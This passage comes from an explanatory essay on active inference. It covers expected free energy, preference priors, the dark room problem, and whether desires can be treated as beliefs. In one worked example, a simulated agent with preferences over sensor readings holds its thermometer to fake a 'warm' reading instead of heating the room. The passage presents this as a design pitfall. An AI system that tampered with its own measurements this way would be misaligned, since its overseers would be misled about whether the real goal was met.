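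| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

The results separate the effects of ambiguity from those of novelty well. In Frozen Lake, a scan permanently lowers ambiguity, so the older method, which accounts for ambiguity but not novelty, does as well as the full one. In RockSample, checking a rock changes only what the agent knows. The agent with the novelty term is the only one that ever checks a rock, and all the others go straight to the exit.

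The experiments provide less evidence about the planning correction, because every method except the first includes it and no method has the full epistemic corrections without it. Adding it alone made no clear difference in Frozen Lake and raised success in Wumpus World from 1.2% to 5.5%.

They also don't show that a reward maximiser needs a novelty term. Like the one-move reward maximiser in the T-maze, all these agents hold their beliefs about the parameters fixed during planning, so none of them can plan to check a rock and then act on the result. RockSample was originally a benchmark for POMDP solvers, which maximise reward and plan over their future beliefs. An optimal solver would earn at least 4.01 on average, because there is a strategy that earns that much. The novelty term may still be a substitute that needs less computation, since planning over future beliefs quickly becomes demanding,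 but testing that would require a comparison with such a solver.

### Derived or added

EFE can be written as the VFE of a suitable model, but it doesn't follow from VFE minimisation alone. The designer has to add epistemic priors or the equivalent entropy corrections. Nuijten and colleagues write that the choice of entropy correction is the only part of their framework specific to active inference. Without such a correction, the agent still minimises VFE but has no built-in drive to seek information.

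Advocates also derive EFE in another way. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls EFE the analogue of VFE for whole trajectories, and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of EFE to a version of the free energy principle that describes the paths of physical systems. In this account, EFE enters as a prior over an agent's paths. But this derivation also needs an assumption beyond VFE minimisation. The version by Da Costa and colleagues assumes that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does.

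None of this makes EFE a bad objective. Millidge and colleagues, who did the most to undermine its derivation, say their results are not a direct argument against using it, and they encourage researchers to try other objectives too. A designer who chooses EFE is deciding how much to value information, just like one who adds an exploration bonus to a reward.

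## How a probability distribution can stand for preferences

An active inference agent has a preference prior, p̃, where most other agents have a utility or reward function. Either can be converted into the other with a line of algebra. But the designer has to make some choices that expected utility theory leaves open, such as how much utility to assign to information and whether the agent's preferences should be over states of the world or over its sensor readings.

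### From utility to probability and back

Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston (2021), in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, turn utilities into a preference prior with a softmax, the function that also turns policy scores into probabilities. The version that Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use has a scale parameter as well:

p̃(o) = exp(u(o)/k) / Z

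Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o, k is a positive number that sets the scale, and Z is the sum of exp(u(o)/k) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log p̃(o) = u(o)/k − log Z

The last term is the same for every outcome, so it cannot affect a choice. A difference in log preference is therefore a difference in utility divided by k. In the heating example, a warm room had utility 10 and a cold one 0. Every prior in this table represents those utilities:

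| k | Preferred probability of a warm room | Difference in log preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 10 nats |
| 4.55 | 0.90 | 2.2 nats |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1 nat |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.1 nats |

Running the heater lowers utility by 3, but p̃ covers only outcomes, not actions. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues deal with such cases by enlarging the state to include the previous state and action. "Warm, with the heater on" then has utility 7 and "warm, with the heater off" has 10. They extend the prior to sequences of states in the same way, multiplying probabilities where utilities would be added over time.

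The conversion works only if Z is finite. Da Costa and colleagues assume finitely many outcomes with finite utilities, which guarantees this. If utility rises by one with every extra dollar, without limit, Z is infinite whatever the value of k. The same is true of an agent that is indifferent among infinitely many outcomes.

Whether a utility function can be turned into a preference prior sometimes depends on k. Suppose an agent wants to stay near home, and its utility at n metres is −2 log n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Then p̃ is proportional to n^(−2/k). The sum of n^(−2/k) over all n is 1.64 when k is 1 but infinite when k is 2, and an infinite sum can't be scaled to 1. The agent can therefore have a preference prior only if its preference for being near home is strong enough relative to k.

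An outcome with zero probability under p̃ has an infinite penalty, because −log 0 is infinite. The agent will reject any policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome, and if every policy has some chance of it, the agent cannot rank them. No finite utility produces a zero, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rule out infinitely bad outcomes, so a zero in the prior expresses a preference that ordinary expected utility cannot.

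Designers usually give a terrible outcome a very small preferred probability instead of zero, but the logarithm turns even a tiny probability into a moderate penalty. A preferred probability of one in a billion gives a penalty of 20.7 nats. If the alternative has almost no penalty, a 1% chance of the terrible outcome adds about 0.2 nats to the expected penalty. An EFE agent would accept that chance to learn the answer to a single yes/no question, which provides up to 0.69 nats of information.

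### The unit of utility starts to matter

The unit of utility is arbitrary in expected utility theory, but expected free energy adds utility to information gain, which already has a unit. Doubling the utilities therefore doubles their weight relative to information gain.

Suppose option A brings 1 nat of utility and no information, while option B brings no utility and 0.69 nats of information. The agent chooses A, because its total of 1 is higher than B's 0.69. If the designer halves all the utilities, A's total falls to 0.5 and the agent chooses B. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, halving the utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences, yet here it reverses the agent's choice.

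Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the objective in a form that makes the trade explicit. With k for the scale, the agent maximises

expected utility + k × information gain

So k is the amount of utility the agent will give up for one nat of information. A and B tie when k is 1.44. Wei warns that a large k can leave an agent "distracted" from its task by information, and advises designers to make differences in reward large enough to prevent this. The size needed depends on the environment. His formal condition refers to how an optimal policy would behave, which he concedes can be hard to know in advance.

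The temperature that Friston and his co-authors put in the softmax over policies cannot replace k. Its inverse, the precision, multiplies G as a whole, so changing it makes choices more or less random but doesn't change how the policies rank. With the original utilities, the agent picks A 58% of the time at a precision of 1 and 96% of the time at a precision of 10. With the utilities halved, a higher precision only makes the agent pick B more often.

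### A target to match

p̃ also differs from a utility function in that its values are frequencies the agent tries to match. A preference of 0.9 for a warm room represents how strongly the agent wants warmth, but it also means the agent tries to have the room warm 90% of the time.

The heater in the running example makes the room warm with probability 0.9. Suppose a better heater always makes it warm. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the better heater, however mild its preference for warmth. For an EFE agent that prefers a 0.9 probability of warmth, the ordinary heater has a risk of zero because its predicted distribution equals the preferred one, while the better heater has a risk of 0.105 nats. Adding the thermometer's ambiguity of 0.325 gives scores of 0.325 for the ordinary heater and 0.430 for the better one, so the agent chooses the ordinary heater even though it sometimes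 fails. The observation form of EFE gives the same ranking, with scores of 0.325 and 0.350.

Wei describes this as matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward. In the state form, the agent gets credit for the spread of its predicted states. Here the credit for an uncertain room temperature (0.325 nats) exceeds the loss in expected log preference (0.220 nats). If the preference for a warm room is raised to 0.99, the agent chooses the better heater in both forms. As k approaches zero, the prior puts all its probability on the best outcomes, and the agent no longer benefits from missing them.

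Because of this matching, the state form also depends on how finely the designer lists the outcomes. Suppose the designer splits "warm" into "warm with the lamp on" and "warm with the lamp off", and gives each the utility that "warm" had. This doesn't change how an expected utility maximiser ranks policies. But for the EFE agent, a policy that leaves the lamp to chance in a warm room now scores up to 0.69 nats better than one that fixes whether the lamp is on.

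### Wanting a reading or wanting a warm room

A designer can state preferences over observations, which are what the agent senses, or over hidden states. Preferences over hidden states can cover things the agent never senses directly, such as whether the room is actually warm, as long as its model contains them.

Preferences over observations are often more practical than preferences over states. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that a designer needs a full generative model before specifying preferences over states. In deep active inference, where a neural network learns the hidden states, it may be impossible to tell which learned state means "warm". Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues describe a common design that treats reward as another kind of sensory data and makes it the preferred observation. Such an agent prefers the reward signal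 itself, regardless of what the signal was meant to measure.

The difference matters most when the agent can change its sensor's reading without changing the room. Suppose the agent can hold the thermometer in its hand, which makes it read "warm" for certain while the room still has even odds of being warm. The agent's model includes this effect, and the agent has no preference about where its hand is. As before, its preferred distributions give probability 0.9 to a warm room and 0.82 to a warm reading.

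| In nats | Heat the room | Hold the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0 | 0.511 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| G, state form | 0.325 | 0.511 |
| Negative expected log preference for the reading | 0.471 | 0.198 |
| Information gain | 0.146 | 0 |
| G, observation form | 0.325 | 0.198 |

An agent with preferences over thermometer readings holds the thermometer to get the reading it prefers. A better model doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs an accurate model of hands and thermometers to plan the trick. The designer could make the hand's position observable and add a preference against touching the thermometer, but every other trick would need a similar fix.

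The agent with preferences over states heats the room, but only if the heater is good enough. Holding the thermometer improves its score by 0.325 nats because the reading becomes perfectly predictable, and ambiguity measures only predictability. If the heater raised the chance of a warm room to just 0.6, heating would score 0.636, and this agent would hold the thermometer too. It wouldn't be deceived about the room, but the predictable reading would improve its score more than the small gain in warmth would.

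Preferences over states protect an agent only against tricks that its model accounts for. If a passer-by warms the thermometer and the agent's model doesn't include that possibility, the agent will conclude that the room is probably warm and may turn the heater off.

### What the sensor allows

Preferences over states and over observations are not independent if they belong to one joint distribution. The usual assumption is that the preferred joint distribution has the same likelihood as the generative model. In other words, the agent wants each state to produce the readings that it normally produces. The preference for a reading is then a sum over states:

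p̃(o) = Σ p(o|s) p̃(s)

Let x be the preferred probability of a warm room. With a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, the preferred probability of a warm reading is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

Since x lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Even an agent that wants a warm room with certainty cannot consistently want more than 90% warm readings, because a warm room gives warm readings only 90% of the time. A preference of 0.95 for warm readings would require x to be 1.0625, which is impossible for a probability.

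Champion and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a sensor is right 60% of the time and a designer wants one reading with probability 0.8. Solving for the state preferences gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. Rescaling them doesn't help, because the solution is unique. In general, the compatible preferences over observations are the weighted averages of the observation distributions that the individual states produce. Any preference is therefore compatible with a perfect sensor, but only indifference is compatible with a useless sensor that gives even odds in both states.

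The limit also affects the choice of k. A designer who wants a less curious agent can make its log preferences steeper. There is no limit to how steep preferences over states can be, but with the 90% thermometer one reading can be at most 9 times as probable as the other, a difference of 2.2 nats. With the 60% sensor, the maximum difference is 0.4 nats.

### Four formulas for expected free energy

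Champion and colleagues used this constraint to examine how four common formulas for EFE are related. The table shows the value each formula gives for heating and for waiting in the room example, with no hand on the thermometer.

| Formulation | Heat | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.589 |
| Negative expected log preference over observations − information gain | 0.325 | 0.589 |
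| Risk over states + ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.836 |
| Expected energy, −E[log p̃(s,o)], − entropy of predicted states | 0.325 | 0.836 |

The two formulas over observations are always equal. The two over states are equal if the preference prior and the generative model share a likelihood. Under the same condition, the state value equals the observation value plus the average divergence between the agent's belief after each observation and the belief the preferred distribution would imply after the same observation, so the state value is never lower. This gap is 0.247 nats for waiting, and it is zero for every policy when each observation identifies its state.

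Designers therefore have to choose between two definitions, each with a drawback. Those who start from risk over observations can relate all four formulas to it, but Champion and colleagues found no rigorous justification for that starting point. Risk over states can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but only two of the formulas follow from it.

Champion and colleagues also write that minimising the state version will minimise the observation version, since the state version is an upper bound on it. That doesn't follow, because the policy with the lowest bound need not have the lowest value. The hand on the thermometer is a counterexample. If the agent's preferences give a warm room probability 0.9 and it is indifferent about its hand, the shared likelihood implies a preferred probability of 0.91 for a warm reading. Heating then scores better by 0.19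 nats under the state version, but holding the thermometer scores better by 0.27 nats under the observation version. The two versions can therefore lead to different behaviour, which they leave as an open question.

As Champion and colleagues stress, a designer can still build a working agent with either kind of preference. Problems arise when the designer wants both kinds in one agent or assumes that a result for one kind also holds for the other.

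The phrase "preferences as priors" can be confusing because a planning agent needs both a prediction model and a preference prior, and some older papers wrote the two with the same symbol. Champion and colleagues prove that if the two share a likelihood and give the same posterior after each observation, their priors over states must be identical, so the agent predicts exactly what it prefers. In the room example, an agent that expects even odds and sees a cold reading should believe the room is cold with probability 0.9. Applying Bayes' rule to its preferences after the same reading gives that state a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore has to keep the two calculations separate to distinguish its situation from its preferences.

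### Four kinds of goal in a small grid

Few studies have examined how much the choice of prior affects an agent's performance. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four kinds of prior, which come from combining two choices. The first is whether the goal is "hard", with nearly all the probability on one state, or "soft", with the probability spread over several states and more on those nearer the target. The second is whether to use "goal shaping", in which the designer gives the agent a different prior for each time step so that the priors mark out a route. Without goal shaping, a single prior for the final goal applies at every step.

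The environment was a three-by-three grid without obstacles. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They always knew which square they were in but had to learn what the four actions did. They had no record of their past actions, so they had to infer them from what they observed. Each of the 200 episodes allowed four moves, which makes 256 possible action sequences. Only six, the orderings of two moves down and two to the right, reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind.

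| | Soft goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards |
| Without goal shaping | Sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes | Smaller drop near episode 50, then a similar level |

Without shaping, agents with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard goals. Torresan and colleagues report 15% and 14.2%, which appear to be the shares of time that agents spent at the goal. An agent needs all four moves to get there, so it can spend at most one time step in five at the goal. If so, agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes with soft goals and 71% with hard ones. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from.

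The agents without shaping did worse partly because risk can favour a policy whose consequences the agent doesn't know. Suppose a hard goal gives probability 0.001 to each of the eight other squares. If the agent knows it will be in a particular wrong square, the risk is 6.9 nats. If it gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 3.9 nats, because a spread-out prediction overlaps with the goal a little. A correct route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 20.7 nats, while four steps with the equal-probability prediction total 15.8 nats. So an agent that considered only risk would choose the unfamiliar policy even if it knew the way to the goal.

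Torresan and colleagues observed this pattern in their agents and called it an implicit drive to explore. The agents still reached the goal fairly often because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it. An agent that followed its most probable policy would have failed more often.

Hard goals with shaping avoid the problem. A route that matches the prior at every step has a total risk close to zero, so no unfamiliar policy can score as well. Soft goals with shaping work less well because each move is deterministic and puts the agent in one definite square, which never matches a preference spread over several.

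The success of hard, shaped goals is weak evidence that the agent can plan, since the designer had already worked out the route. Shaped agents also settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, as measured by the divergence between the transition probabilities they had learned and the true ones. Unshaped agents made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

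*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports a similar side effect in simulated agents that have to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen. Raising the precision of the relevant bodily signal can make such an agent attend to an urgent need, and so can giving that need more weight in the preference prior. Reweighting the preferences changed the likelihood the agent learned, even though preferences don't enter the rule for learning it. An agent that concentrates on one need visits a narrower range of bodily states, so its beliefs about the others stay close to where they started.

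Reweighting had an inconsistent effect on survival. On the original maps, it helped where the standard agent struggled and hurt where that agent already coped. It did not help on further maps designed to be difficult, and the largest benefit came on the easiest maps.

### Where the prior comes from

Minimising free energy doesn't give an agent a goal, because the mathematics works equally well with a prior for warm rooms or cold ones. Torresan and colleagues accept this, and compare choosing the prior to designing a reward function. They match soft goals to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. They liken goal shaping to reward shaping, which reinforcement learning researchers use to guide an agent towards a distant target.

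In the biological account, evolution supplies the prior, which favours states in which the organism can survive. If the prior is an actual frequency, the scale k is no longer arbitrary. Suppose healthy body temperature follows a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree. A temperature of 38°C is then 2 nats more surprising than 37°C, and 39°C is 8 nats more surprising. This approach works best for variables that the body regulates closely. It gives no obvious way to measure how much someone wants a promotion, because few of their ancestors can have experienced one.

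For most artificial agents, the designer writes the prior, as Torresan and colleagues did. The designer must choose the scale, which variables the preferences cover, and whether the preferences change over time. Expected free energy (EFE) does not determine which choices are right.

Researchers use "learning preferences" to mean different things. In the reward-learning scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the agent's preference for observing rewards stays fixed, and it learns where to find them by counting how often each state produces one. In Shin, Kim and Hwang's *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), the agent learns the prior itself from the behaviour of experts. They present this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from the choices of someone who is pursuing it.

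Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston let the agent form its own preferences from experience, without any reward signal. The agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds to it whenever that outcome occurs, so it comes to prefer familiar outcomes. Suppose an agent on a frozen lake starts with a count of one for falling into a hole and one for finding a Frisbee. After it falls into holes eight times and never finds the Frisbee, the counts are nine and one, and its preferences assign holes a probability of 0.9. Sajid et al. found that learning could produce agents that sought holes as well as agents that sought the Frisbee.

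Champion and colleagues ask whether preferences learned in this way are compatible with the agent's sensor, but do not answer the question. They can be incompatible. For example, a thermometer that is right nine times in ten will show "warm" ten times in a row in a warm room about 35% of the time. After those ten readings, an agent that started with a count of one for each possible reading prefers "warm" with probability 11/12, or about 0.917. No preference over rooms could imply a probability above 0.9, because the thermometer shows "warm" only nine times in ten even when the room is always warm.

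## Whether wanting can be treated as a kind of expecting

In their textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that active inference replaces the notion of value with that of prior belief. An agent's preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it will do and encounter.

People often want things they don't expect, such as winning the lottery, and expect things they don't want, such as a reminder about an unpaid bill. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) argues that this common-sense fact seems incompatible with the foundations of active inference. He says he hasn't seen anyone in the field deal with the contradiction in a way that makes sense to him.

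Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. For example, a thermometer reading and a thermostat setting can both be 20 degrees. If the room is at 17, the thermometer needs correcting, but the thermostat setting is fine and the room needs heating. Many theories of action follow David Hume in holding that people need both beliefs and desires to act, because beliefs alone never motivate anyone.

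Byrnes argues that the two directions of fit also require different kinds of learning. The observation that contradicts a forecast shows what the forecast should have been, but a failed action doesn't show which action would have worked, so he concludes that the agent needs reinforcement learning. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent with a good model can work out the consequences of other actions without trying them. Still, comparing actions is a different computation from correcting a forecast, and active inference planners use expected free energy (EFE) for policies and variational free energy for perception.

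### One prior for both jobs

If wanting is literally a kind of expecting, one distribution serves as both forecast and preference. Suppose the thermometer agent expects a warm room with probability 0.95 because it wants one. Its thermometer, which is right nine times in ten, reads "cold". The probability of a warm room and a "cold" reading is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and that of a cold room and a "cold" reading is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the agent is still 68% sure that the room is warm. If it turns on the heater only when the room is probably cold, it leaves the heater off. With a neutral prior, it would be only 10% sure that the room is warm and would turn the heater on.

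More cold readings would correct the mistake, but a stronger desire takes more of them. This table shows how sure the agent is that the room is warm, if the thermometer's errors are independent:

| Prior for a warm room | After one cold reading | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 92% | 13% |

So the more the agent wants warmth, the longer it takes to notice that it is cold.

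Planning is even harder for such an agent. If it used the same distribution to forecast the result of every policy, it would predict a warm room whether it turned on the heater or waited. The predicted and preferred states would always match, so every policy would have zero risk and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

Schwarz (2013), in *The lure of free energy*, makes a similar objection with the example of reaching for a slice of pizza. To get the slice, he needs to know where it is and where his arm is. If his brain represented the pizza as already in his mouth, it would be hard to explain how he picked it up from the plate. He also asks where the false representation comes from. People mostly "hallucinate" pleasant and useful outcomes, so something else in the mind must be selecting them, and that seems to be a desire.

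### Priors too firm to revise

One way to treat wanting as a kind of expecting is to make some priors so firm that evidence cannot change them. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Filan, Kulveit says, for example, that evolution has fixed the brain's prediction of the signals it receives about body temperature. When the body cools, the brain can't remove the prediction error by getting used to the cold, so it has to warm the body. Kulveit suggests that more specific goals are learned. A person comes to believe that they will be wearing a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, and this belief leads them to pick one up on the way out.

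A firm prior isn't enough to make the thermometer agent heat the room. Suppose the agent is certain that the room is warm. A cold reading has a surprise of 2.3 nats and a warm one 0.1, so the agent could lower its surprise by changing the reading. But it attributes the cold reading to a thermometer error and predicts that the next reading will be warm with probability 0.9 whatever it does, so if it chose actions by their predicted results, it would have no reason to turn on the heater. A fixed prior about the room leads to heating only if the prediction error triggers the heater directly, like a reflex.

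The theory explains movement through reflexes. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. Filan asks why the brain wouldn't satisfy a prediction of holding a cup by looking at a picture of a hand holding one. Kulveit answers that a static picture would rarely fit the rest of a person's model. He says perceiving and acting differ mainly at the edge of the system, where muscles can change to match a prediction but light receptors cannot. That could explain how a prediction moves an arm, but not how the brain chooses which prediction to send to the muscles.

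*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that a prediction firm enough to act as a desire cannot also be a belief that responds to evidence. The argument depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which determines how much weight a prediction or a signal gets. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and its sensors report 35°C. If both are normally distributed with equal precision, the updated belief is halfway between them, at 36°C. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the signal, the updated belief is 36.8°C. The prediction then resists revision, as a goal should, but the agent also believes that its temperature is already close to the goal.

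For movement, this means the brain must give less weight to signals about where the arm is while predicting that it is somewhere else. But Yon and colleagues point out that people can monitor a reach and correct it when something unexpected disturbs it. A defender could reply that the brain ignores signals from the muscles but still relies on vision. The accurate visual estimate of where the hand is would then function as a belief, and the separate prediction of where it should be would function as a desire.

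Yon and colleagues also cite drug addiction, in which people can feel strongly compelled to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding. This is weaker evidence, because an addict could predict both taking the drug and not enjoying it without contradiction.

A further problem is how an agent with fixed priors could learn new values. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that predictive explanations of motivation are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a later version of his challenge, in which an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to survive long periods of thirst without water, or the agent would revise it and stop looking for water. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it should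 stop acting on the prediction at once. Evolution could have built in an exception for contaminated water, but the agent would need a vast number of other exceptions. An agent whose desires are separate from its predictions can stop wanting that water.

### Why not stay in the dark?

The best-known objection to explaining action by prediction is the dark room problem. If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens, and stay there.

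Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They reply that surprise depends on the agent's model, and a human's model doesn't predict long stays in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) formally distinguishes the entropy of the agent's states, H[S], from their average surprise under a particular model m, H[S|m].

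Suppose an agent's model gives probability 0.01 to darkness and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among four lit scenes. Each moment in the dark has a surprise of 4.6 nats, even though the darkness never changes. In a lit place where the four scenes alternate at random, each moment has a surprise of only 1.4 nats. The agent therefore prefers the varied place to the constant one.

The reply works only as long as the agent doesn't learn to expect the dark. Suppose it got its probabilities by counting, with one dark moment in its first hundred. After 900 more moments in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of 0.90, and the surprise falls to 0.1 nats. To keep the agent from staying in the dark, the expectation of light has to be a fixed prior or a separate preference.

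Hunger alone doesn't solve the dark room problem. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's remark that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They accept that an agent will leave the room if it predicts that it doesn't stay in dark rooms, but they doubt that people make such predictions. They also worry that such an explanation could fit any behaviour. People would dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

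Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents predict optimistically, for example by expecting adequate glucose levels throughout a famine. They say there is "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs. Whether a prediction acts as one or the other depends on its precision, which changes with experience. In a hunger striker, for instance, political expectations have temporarily become more precise than bodily ones. They can therefore also answer Klein that a prediction can be firm without being permanently fixed.

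Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, which is a goal, and then discovers that she isn't. She revises the prediction, and the goal becomes a belief. But many children in her position would know they were bad at maths and still want to be good at it, and a single prediction can't be both a goal and a belief at once. Van de Cruys and colleagues also make precision depend on the agent's confidence that it can attain the outcome, yet people go on wanting things they know they can't have.

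In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent's predictions about its body would all come true there, but they doubt that anyone would stay. The agent might leave because it also makes optimistic predictions, such as seeing friends and going on hikes. But those predictions are optimistic only for someone who wants friends and hikes; an optimistic hermit might predict a day of solitary meditation. They conclude that the appeal to optimism reintroduces desires.

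Some defenders of the free energy principle also dislike the word "optimism". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) dismisses the dark room problem, arguing that surprise is relative to a model. But it points out that a dark-seeking agent would also be "optimistic" in this sense, because it expects to reach the states its model favours.

Sun and Firestone's other argument concerns pessimistic predictions. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If firm predictions fulfilled themselves, this one would make the person drink more. Likewise, investors who foresee a crash don't try to cause one. Van de Cruys and colleagues could answer that these predictions lack the precision that leads to action. But people can be very confident of bad outcomes, so this precision would have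 to depend on something besides confidence, most obviously whether the person wants the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that desires influence beliefs. Kulveit says his account predicts wishful thinking, such as mistaking strangers for a friend one hopes to see. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite the placebo effect and people's tendency to rate their own competence above average. But this evidence shows only that wanting something can make people expect it more. It would also fit a brain in which beliefs and desires are separate but desires sometimes bias beliefs.

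Curiosity is another reason to leave the dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that agents that minimise EFE leave because they expect to learn something outside. But an agent that has learned everything about the outside world would need some other reason to go there. Sun and Firestone also point out that curiosity doesn't explain why people replay a favourite song they know by heart.

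The appeal to an agent's model solves the dark room problem mathematically, but it needs a prior that favours light, food or company. In another version of the reply, that prior comes from the states in which creatures of that kind are usually found. Schwarz objects that what is typical is often not what an animal seeks. Most of an insect's thousands of offspring die very young without trying to die, and individuals actively pursue mating even though it can be extremely rare in a population.

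### Separate distributions

An agent can avoid most of these problems if it has one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants. Schwarz suspected in 2013 that Friston's papers really required this. He found it more plausible than using a single prior for both, but much less revolutionary, because perception and action would then minimise different quantities.

Junker and colleagues trace this design to a 2015 paper by Friston and others that introduced expected free energy (EFE). The agent stores its preferred outcomes separately from the tables that describe the world, so it can revise those tables without changing what it prefers.

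Suppose the thermometer agent has a neutral prior of 0.5 for prediction and a separate preference of 0.95 for a warm room. A cold reading lowers its belief that the room is warm to 10% but leaves its preference at 0.95. The heater works as before, but waiting now leaves the room as it is. Heating then has a risk of 0.02 nats and waiting has a risk of 2.38 nats, while the thermometer's ambiguity is the same for both. The agent heats the room because it believes the room is cold and prefers it warm.

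Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue environment. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They argue that its preferred outcomes work like desires, because they guide action and don't change when the agent learns about its surroundings. An agent with separate distributions for preferences and expectations can therefore want one outcome while expecting another. Byrnes's objection holds against agents with a single prior, but not against these planning agents.

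Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) defend active inference in a similar way in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They answer the worry that its mathematics has no term for desire by identifying terms within expected free energy (EFE) that play the role of desires. Their defence succeeds because they accept that beliefs and desires are different, and it therefore cannot support the stronger view that desires are nothing but beliefs.

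That stronger view gets much of its appeal from the word "belief". In active inference, any probability distribution can count as a belief, so calling a preference prior a belief doesn't show that it should fit the world. The agent's predictions and preferences share only their notation, which lets EFE compare them, but the preference prior still works much like a utility function.

A single learning rule for both distributions would unify wanting and expecting more substantially. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston's agents learn preferences the same way they learn about their surroundings, by counting outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent choosing at random from a restaurant menu. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it comes to prefer spaghetti, orders it more often still, and eventually eats nothing else. The agent can hardly come to like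 one dish while expecting another, because the same experience shapes both distributions. Real diners, by contrast, can decide after one bite that they dislike a dish. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can have either a single kind of state with a single learning rule, or a full account of motivation, but not both.

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the distinction between wanting and expecting unnecessary and defines desire as an inference from the agent's changing emotions to the precision of its policies. In standard EFE models, however, this precision doesn't change how policies rank, so it can explain how strongly an agent desires something but not what it desires.

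More narrowly, active inference does unify deciding to do something with expecting to do it. Its agents treat their own policies as hidden variables, so an agent that is about to heat the room also predicts that it will. This prediction can go against the agent's preferences, because the probability of a policy depends on habit as well as EFE. Suppose an agent's habits assign a probability of 0.95 to drinking too much, but staying sober has an EFE one nat lower. The agent then expects to drink too much with a probability of about 87%, even though it prefers the results of staying sober. To guard against this by taking less cash or warning its friends, it would also need to model how its habits will affect it later in the evening and how it can interfere with them.

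## Recovering reinforcement learning and control theory as special cases

An active inference agent that keeps its preferences separate from its predictions has the same components as most other planners: a model, a ranking of outcomes and a rule for choosing. Its objective can therefore be compared with theirs term by term. In 2012, *What is value* proposed replacing the cost functions of optimal control with prior beliefs, and advocates have since derived several older theories from expected free energy (EFE). Some of these derivations drop a term and others take a limit, so they don't all support the same claim.

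### Expected utility

In its observation form, EFE is the negative expected log preference minus the information gain. If the information gain is deleted and the preference prior is defined as a softmax of the utilities, EFE ranks policies exactly as expected utility does. This objective recovery is exact but trivial. A reward with a bonus for visiting blue rooms also "contains" expected utility, because deleting the bonus recovers it.

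Da Costa and colleagues have a better argument in their paper on reward maximisation, which takes a limit instead of deleting anything. They give each state a preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β (one divided by the earlier scale k) sets how steep the preferences are. If the agent can see the state, then

G = −β E[R] − H[future states] + constant

As β grows, the reward outweighs the entropy H, and the action sequence with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. The entropy only breaks ties, favouring the sequence that leaves more future states open.

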